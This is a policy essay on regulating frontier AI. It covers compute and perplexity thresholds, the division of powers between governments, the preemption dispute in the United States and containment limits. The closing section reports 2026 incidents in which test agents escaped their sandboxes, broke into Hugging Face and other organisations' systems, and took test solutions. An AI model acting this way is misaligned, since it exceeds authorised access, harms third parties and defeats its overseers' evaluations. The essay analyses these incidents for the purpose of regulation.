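The EU AI Act also has a list of "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Regulators look at the purpose the developer states in its instructions and advertising, and bank or labour inspectors can check how the system is used in practice. A developer can try to avoid the rules by writing "not for hiring" in its terms of service, but a customer who uses the system for hiring anyway takes on the developer's duties. The list can also cover very simple programs, so the Act exempts some that only perform narrow procedural tasks.

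Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He was right about discrimination and medical errors, which depend heavily on the setting. But a frontier model has no single intended use, and it can do harm before it has any users, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's internal use of AI as well as its products.

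### How a fixed compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, it will need C / r^t operations after t years. The requirement falls tenfold every log 10 / log r years.

Take a capability that needs 10^26 operations today:

| Yearly improvement | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Time to fall tenfold |
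|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

At the threefold rate, the gap between the American and European thresholds is worth only about two years of progress.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold reduction a year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. A sixfold rate is just outside that range, but it's worth considering because the estimate covers only models up to 2023 and leaves out improvements that developers make after the initial training. But some techniques may save compute only in very large training runs,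 so a small developer may not get the full benefit.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models over time, even as it misses more of the dangerous ones. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and some will use them to train models well behind the best.

Reinforcement learning makes the count of training operations less meaningful. In this training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success. California's definition includes the operations used for it, but each one may add much more or much less capability than an operation of initial training, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability. Developers can also keep training a model after its release, so there is no obvious date on which to take the total.

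Training compute totals leave out the compute a model uses at run time. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token. A direct answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10^17. The second answer may be far better, but the training total is the same for both, and the customer may decide how long the model works. According to Bengio and colleagues, this extra computation has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. They also found that larger training runs still produce better models, so training compute remains a useful rough first filter.

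### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the result of training instead of the effort. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the fourth root of 0.01 is about 0.316. Perplexity is one divided by this number, or about 3.16. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

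Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.15, which they call log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Lower scores are better. A better model might assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3 to the same tokens, for a perplexity of 1.87 and a log-perplexity of 0.63.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of their training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The perplexities in the table are calculated assuming natural logarithms.

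| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki thinks most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, better prediction is the main source of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could help produce many rapid improvements in pretraining, the initial training on this data, as soon as 2027.

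Such improvements would quickly make a compute threshold obsolete. A perplexity threshold would last longer, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much compute its developer used. Developers can also forecast perplexity from smaller training runs, so they would usually know before a large run whether it would cross the threshold.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and that these limits can change as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also argue that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. To pass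 the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki gave no starting date either. His example of a milestone for passing a limit is developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Without an agreed test for when monitoring is good enough, each company could declare that it had met the condition.

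Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 250 on the same 1,000-byte text. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by bytes instead, and converting to bits, gives both models the same score of about 0.36 bits per byte. Suleyman favours this unit for future comparisons, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft could publish a directly comparable log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data. Other companies would need a common test set, kept secret by someone independent so that it didn't end up in their training data.

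The most serious weakness is that perplexity misses everything developers do after pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's own chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from improvements that perplexity doesn't measure.

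In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models would have continued without better text prediction. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. His predictions used each model's release date and the log-perplexity of the model it was built on, which measures how poorly that model predicts text. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued without better prediction.

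If the result carries over to companies such as OpenAI, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put their money and researchers into the other methods. Ivanov got much the same result with web text and other material, which resolves one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that a test on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them more on code.

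A company could also make its score worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it can be as capable as any other model. A subtler change would also work. If a model assigned one token in a thousand a probability of 10^-100, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.23, more than the gap between GPT-4 and the model that solved open mathematics problems. An inspector would notice this from the probabilities for individual tokens, but not from the final score alone.

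Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so scores have a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 would remove a sixth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger leaps as scores approached it.

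Perplexity is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a cap. A sharp fall is a good reason to stop and test a model thoroughly before training it further, but a steady score doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Combining measures and updating them

Every measure has blind spots, but they are in different places. Consider four imaginary developers:

| Developer | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue | Dangerous capability | High-risk use |
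|---|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up without customers trains a very large general model | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| A small company distils a model that is expert at breaking into computers | No | No | Yes | No |
| A university trains a small model that can design viruses | No | No | Yes | No |
| A bank scores loan applicants with a simple model | No | Yes | No | Yes |

How lawmakers combine the tests matters as much as which ones they choose. Requiring both high compute and high revenue would cover none of the four, while covering anyone who meets any one test would include all four and also every large company that has nothing to do with AI. It makes more sense to use each test for what it does well. Lawmakers could use compute to decide who must notify the authorities before training, and capability to decide who needs stronger safeguards, whatever the size of the model or the company.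 They could base the amount of paperwork on a developer's revenue, and rely on the use test to bring the bank under the rules.

Once the rules cover a developer, the duties should usually apply to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the combination of models, hardware and management, so a company may have weak security even if each of its models passes a test in isolation.

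The numbers will still need to change. Lawmakers could have the law divide the compute threshold by three every year to match expected gains in efficiency, but any error in that rate would compound quickly. If efficiency improved only 1.8-fold a year, the threshold would be about thirteen times too low after five years, and the rules would cover many developers that the legislature did not mean to include.

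A regulator can correct such errors as evidence arrives. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold and designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in the state's law every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European approach is better suited to a measure that may be off by a factor of ten within two years. It also lets officials burden a company they dislike or spare one they favour, so they should have to publish their reasons, give notice before a new threshold takes effect, and let developers challenge a designation in court.

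## Dividing powers between cities, states and national governments

After deciding whom the rules cover, lawmakers have to choose which level of government applies them. The European Union's treaties include a general principle, called subsidiarity, that the Union should act only where its member countries cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Starting at the lower level makes sense because local officials know the place and local voters can remove them. Some tasks belong at a higher level, depending on how far the harm spreads, who has the expertise, who can enforce the rule, and what people would learn from trying several rules at once.

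### How to assign a task

Noise from a data centre's cooling fans bothers only the neighbours, and the council that hears their complaints also collects taxes from the centre. But a cyberattack by an escaped model could hit people anywhere. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and prevents an expected $100 million of harm, spread evenly over the American population. California, with about 12% of the population, gets only $12 million of the benefit. If Californians bore the whole cost, a legislature that cared about nobody else would reject the measure. A similarly self-interested state with 6% of the population and no AI companies would demand the measure even if it cost $200 million, twice the harm it would prevent, because others would pay. Only a government that answers to everyone affected has a reason to compare the total cost with the total benefit.

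Real legislatures are less selfish than this. California passed the first American law on safety at frontier AI developers, although many of those developers are based there.

Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires virologists, security clearances and a lot of computing power. Top experts are scarce, and it would be wasteful for all fifty states to hire their own teams even if they could find the people. City inspectors, however, know more about wiring, water pipes and fire exits than any national institute does.

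To enforce a rule, a government needs some practical power over those it regulates. It can fine a company that has offices or money in its territory, cut off a building's electricity, or bar a product from its market. If it can do none of these, compliance is voluntary.

Lawmakers also learn from one another's rules. The Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", an image that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. Such experiments need mistakes that do little harm and someone who compares the results. States could try different warning labels for chatbots without lasting damage, but if they set different rules on releasing models that can design pathogens, the weakest rule would endanger everyone. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia would likewise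 leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states.

These considerations often point to different levels of government for the same task. The experts may work for the national government, while the only inspectors near the laboratory work for the city it is in. The usual solution is to split the task, and American biology is a well-documented example of how to do this.

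### Recombinant DNA in the 1970s

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards.

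About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few should wait. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, argued that researchers should add a second barrier to the laboratory walls by using bacteria too weak to survive outside. The organisers largely left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

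The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for its grantees on 23 June 1976. They had four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| P2 | Limited access and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air that flows inward, safety cabinets |
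| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with at most 1 in 100 million surviving in laboratory tests |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness further tests, for instance in animals, have confirmed |

Researchers could trade one kind of barrier for the other. For many experiments with primate DNA, they had to use either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain.

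Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several Harvard scientists opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for the evening of the day NIH issued its guidelines. After a second hearing in July, the city council asked for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer.

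The board listened to both sides for months. In January 1977 it recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council passed an ordinance in February based on these recommendations. Among other things, laboratories had to use at least an EK2 strain for P3 work and monitor their workers' health. The ordinance covered every laboratory in the city, including private ones that took no federal money and could otherwise ignore the NIH guidelines. A permanent city committee oversaw the work.

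NIH required a third layer inside the institutions. Each had to have a safety committee that reviewed experiments on site, and from 1978 at least two of its members had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community.

Each layer made up for a weakness in another. NIH had the microbiologists, but its only real penalty was to withdraw funding. Cambridge could close a laboratory but had no microbiologists, so it used NIH's levels. The committees could observe daily work in the laboratory, which neither government could. Because everyone used the same scale, a scientist who moved from Cambridge to another city did not have to learn new categories. NIH could also correct the scale, and it relaxed the guidelines from 1978 on as evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than feared.

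The current dispute over state AI laws has a precedent in the regulation of recombinant DNA research. Congress debated several bills in 1977 and 1978, and their supporters disagreed about whether federal law should override stricter local rules. None of the bills passed. Cambridge revised its ordinance for commercial laboratories in 1981 and became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology despite its local rules.

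AI differs from this case in important ways. Most of the biologists depended on federal grants, whereas AI companies raise private money. A leaking laboratory endangers its neighbours first, which gave Cambridge a particular reason to act, but people who live beside an AI data centre are in no more danger from the model than anyone else. The arrangement also never had to withstand a disaster, because the feared epidemic never came. AI regulators can still copy the common scale and the division of work between those who write the rules and those who check the site.

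### Local powers

Cities and counties have the most influence before a data centre is built. They can limit its noise and height, and often its water use. A local refusal can change a project without stopping it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large planned data centre. Annexation would have given the site access to city water. The developer switched to air cooling and continued the project outside the city limits.

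Courts have also had to decide how far a lower government may use such powers for a purpose reserved to a higher one. In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court let California keep its ban on new nuclear power plants because the state had justified it on economic grounds rather than radiation safety, which only the federal government may regulate. Similarly, a county would have a strong legal case for refusing a data centre that would strain the water supply, but it would risk a lawsuit if it refused out of fear of superintelligence and Congress had taken over that subject.

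A city can also use its purchasing power, by making safety information a condition of its contracts, without passing a law that binds anyone else. San José, California, founded a coalition of public agencies that share standard contract terms and ask vendors to describe their AI systems on a common form. Because a single city is a minor customer for a large AI company, its requests are easier to ignore than those of hundreds of agencies using the same form.

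Cities also regulate what people do with AI. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. New York City requires employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the rule gave neither outsiders nor the city's inspectors a way to tell an exempt employer from one breaking the law.

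On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI, with witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them. The hearing put their testimony on the public record, as the Cambridge hearings did, but a hearing creates no duties for developers. The council can pass what it learns to the state legislature, which has more power over the companies.

Voters seem to want their local officials involved. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. According to Keith, the privacy advocate Alan Butler thinks people increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centres as one issue. This creates a risk that residents will ask a zoning board to settle AI safety questions that it has neither the staff nor the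 authority to answer.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers as soon as they start training a model above the 10^26 threshold. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

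Developers above the $500 million revenue threshold must also publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 does not require government approval of a company's plan, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it exactly. The state relies on the prospect of embarrassment to discourage weak plans, and on penalties if companies don't follow the plans they publish.

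New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, so the two laws have similar thresholds and both require developers to publish a framework. But New York will give developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

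Illinois' SB 315 is the third of these laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups it with the California and New York statutes as closely related. Three large states now have similar rules, which weakens the claim that state laws on frontier AI must be a patchwork. However, the laws still require separate filings, and each legislature can amend its own.

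States also limit their own cities. California's SB 53 stops cities and counties from adopting rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Legislators who resent federal preemption have thus preempted local governments themselves. Their purpose is reasonable, because San Francisco and Oakland would gain little from having rival frameworks for the same companies.

### The European Union's division of powers

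The EU divides enforcement of its AI Act by subject. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Member countries' authorities handle most AI products and their uses, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool or an employer's recruitment software.

A model works the same way in Lisbon as in Helsinki, so separate evaluations by all 27 EU member states would waste effort. The use of a recruitment tool, however, depends on local labour law and language, and national inspectors already visit workplaces. If one company makes both the model and the product built on it, the AI Office can supervise both. This avoids a dispute about whether the model or the product caused a failure, but it adds to the Office's workload.

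Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The part of the system run by national governments is less far along, because most duties for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027.

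The EU's AI Act mostly prevents member countries from adding stricter rules on matters it covers, though they can still give workers more protection and further restrict facial recognition in public places. This is roughly what American technology companies want, a single set of rules that lower governments cannot make stricter. But Europe wrote its substantive rules in the same law that limited its member countries, while American politicians first proposed cancelling state laws and have not yet passed anything to replace them.

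### The American dispute over preemption

When a federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. Congress can also specify which state laws it overrides. Under floor preemption, it sets a minimum standard and lets states adopt stricter ones. For example, employers must pay at least the federal minimum wage, and many states require more. If Congress forbids states to go further, the federal rule becomes a ceiling as well.

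The current dispute began with a clause in the House version of the 2025 budget bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language.

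President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding. Butler of EPIC pointed out at the time that a president cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers EPIC's objections to each later step, including a Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state AI laws as already preempted.

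Pressure can weaken or block state AI laws without a court victory. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. The letter evidently did not ruin Fiefia's standing with Utah Republicans, since he went on to defeat a sitting state senator in their primary with 69.5% of the vote.

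#### From a three-year freeze to a floor

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states in control of how AI is used. In exchange, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have faced mandatory safety plans, audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit and transparency rules would also have expired after three years.

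DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office said instead that these laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft made no distinction between preempting laws and "federalizing" them. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to use it in court against other state laws too.

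The FRONTIER Act of July is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

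The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves several points open to litigation. "New" obligations could be those a state creates after the federal law, or any that go beyond the federal ones. Trahan's July summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets, so the sponsors apparently meant the second. A "developer" includes anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, even for internal use, so a bank that owns its model might claim to be a developer when a state tries to regulate it as a user. The July bill would take less power from the states than the June draft, but the section has no expiry date.

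The federal rules could also cover less over time, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them.

States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports from developers and sue those that break the federal rules. If the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause. Involving the states is sensible because fifty-one offices are less likely than one to overlook a violation or go easy on a company the president likes.

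On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make Section 9(b) a minimum standard. Broadband Breakfast reports that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

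LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a federal law that sets minimum rules more likely than one that stops states from going further. But at a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year. The industry's representative, Matt Schruers, expected some movement but doubted it would go far.

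#### The arguments for and against a single rulebook

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents one national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gives an example of conflicting rules. Some laws require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. He says that such conflicts cost small businesses the most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states.

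CCIA's chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. He estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

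The complaint about small businesses is reasonable for broad laws on hiring or chatbots, but it barely applies to SB 53 or RAISE. Their revenue thresholds exempt small companies from the main duties, and the larger companies that have those duties can afford to file in three states.

Opponents of preemption argue that Congress has done very little about AI and would block the states that have acted. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who now runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum. Fiefia objects even to a temporary freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts would then need to set aside a state law only where it directly conflicted with the federal one.

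For catastrophic risk, a national standard is the right goal, as the industry argues, because the harm crosses borders and there are few experts. But the industry's opponents have the better argument about timing, because an existing state rule protects people better than a federal rule that may never pass. If Congress sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, protection won't depend entirely on its first attempt. Governments can reduce the extra paperwork by accepting one another's forms, which is simpler than abolishing state laws. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with a suitable federal standard for incident reports in place of its own.

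### One developer under several authorities

Imagine a company with $800 million in annual revenue, offices in California and a data centre in Texas. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the Californian threshold and twenty times the European one. It has customers in New York and the EU. In December 2026 its position is as follows:

| Authority | What it can require | Main penalty |
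|---|---|---|
| Texas city or county | Building permits; zoning approval if the site is inside a city | Refusal of a permit |
| Texas | Reduced power use in a grid emergency, if the site is new and draws at least 75 megawatts; no AI built to incite crime or self-harm | Disconnection; fines |
| California | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
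| New York, from 1 January | Registration, safety framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| United States | Export licences for controlled technology; honest advertising | Fines and criminal charges |
| European Commission | Notification, testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | $24 million, which is 3% of turnover |

Texas hosts the data centre but has the least control over the models trained there. Its counties generally have no zoning power, so a site outside city limits may face little local review. The state's 2025 AI law mostly covers systems built with harmful intent, and it overrides local AI ordinances. The grid operator could order the data centre to use less electricity in a blackout, but it would have no similar authority if one of the models were helping someone attack hospitals.

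State and EU duties overlap most in paperwork. California, New York and the EU all require developers to explain how they assess severe risks. A developer can probably write one framework for all three, as OpenAI has done for California and the EU. Incident reports are harder to combine because the deadlines differ. California normally allows 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, allows 2 to 15 days depending on the type of harm. During an emergency, engineers would have to classify the same event three ways before they fully understood it.

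The company's customers have other duties. If an employer in New York City uses the model to rank job applicants, it must commission the bias audit, although it will probably need information that only the developer has.

None of the American authorities in the table has to judge whether the model is safe before the company releases it. The federal government tests models, but only with the developer's consent. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but it can't stop the company from using it internally in Texas. California would learn about that use from a quarterly summary that the company writes itself. The fines are also modest. California's maximum for one violation equals about eleven hours of the company's revenue, and the EU's equals about eleven days.

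If the company's revenue fell to $450 million a year but the model stayed the same, California would no longer require the framework or the quarterly summaries. The European duties would still apply because they depend on the model.

The FRONTIER Act could make a larger difference. It counts a company's revenue and AI spending over 36 months. With steady revenue of $800 million a year, this company would have earned $2.4 billion, below the $5 billion at which the strictest federal duties begin. It would count as a "large" developer only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. Suppose it had spent $900 million. The bill would then require it to report on new models and critical incidents, but not to have a framework or an annual audit. As introduced, Section 9(b) would also cancel the California and New York requirements for a framework. The company would therefore have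 fewer safety duties than it had before the federal law, apart from California's protection for whistleblowers, which is outside the three areas.

California could keep its framework under Trahan's revision because its law is stricter on that point. The federal bill is stricter on stolen weights because it counts every theft as a critical safety incident, while California counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A court that had to decide which law as a whole was "more protective" would have no obvious answer. It could instead compare the laws duty by duty and keep the stricter rule each time, but a company would then still have to consult both laws.

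## Building limits into AI systems and access to them

The imaginary developer with a data centre in Texas has to write a safety framework and report incidents, but hardly anyone tells it what to build. A regulator who wants to contain its models would also have to specify limits on what a model can do while it runs, who may use its most dangerous capabilities, and who can copy its weights. Each limit makes the model somewhat less useful, and outsiders need a way to check that the limit works.

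### Models that escaped their tests in 2026

OpenAI disclosed the best-known escape on 21 July. While it was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could exploit security flaws, the models left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that they gained access to the test's solutions in the company's production database. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. MeriTalk (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged its system had accessed four other publicly available services.

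Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside evaluators and entered three organisations' systems without permission. At Meta, a mistake in setting up a test gave a model internet access, and the model hacked another company.

The clearest lesson is that limits must apply during testing as well as after release. They should also apply to outside evaluators, whose security may be weaker than the developer's. Before each test, somebody should confirm that the environment is closed, for instance by running a harmless program that tries to contact an outside server. If the program succeeds, the test shouldn't start. This check wouldn't stop a model that finds an unknown flaw, but it would catch mistakes like Meta's.

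Developers also need to detect when a model escapes. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A rule could require developers to keep network records where their models cannot alter them, and to warn victims as soon as they discover a break-in. Existing duties do little to help. California's law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injured no one would not qualify on that ground.

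Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, sees the Hugging Face case as less alarming. He told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI had indeed told the agents to look for ways to exploit systems, but that makes the case more useful to a regulator. The agents were pursuing an assigned goal by means nobody had authorised, so a ban on AI systems that set their own goals might not have covered them. Rules also have to limit the means AI systems use to pursue the goals they are given.

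### Limits on purpose and autonomy

In January 2026, six months before the break-in, Suleyman complained that the AI industry was putting alignment before containment. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that by containment he meant enforceable limits on the AI system itself. He argued that trying to align a system with human values is little more than "asking nicely" unless those limits are in place.

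This order of priorities suits a regulator because an inspector can check whether a program can reach the internet, but nobody can reliably test whether a model shares human values.

In September, Suleyman's division at Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, stay within the scope that people have authorised, and stop work when that authorisation expires. They may not set their own goals, give themselves more access or hide records of their actions from auditors. Customers can adjust a model's behaviour in other ways but cannot override these requirements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task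 rather than break a rule to complete it.

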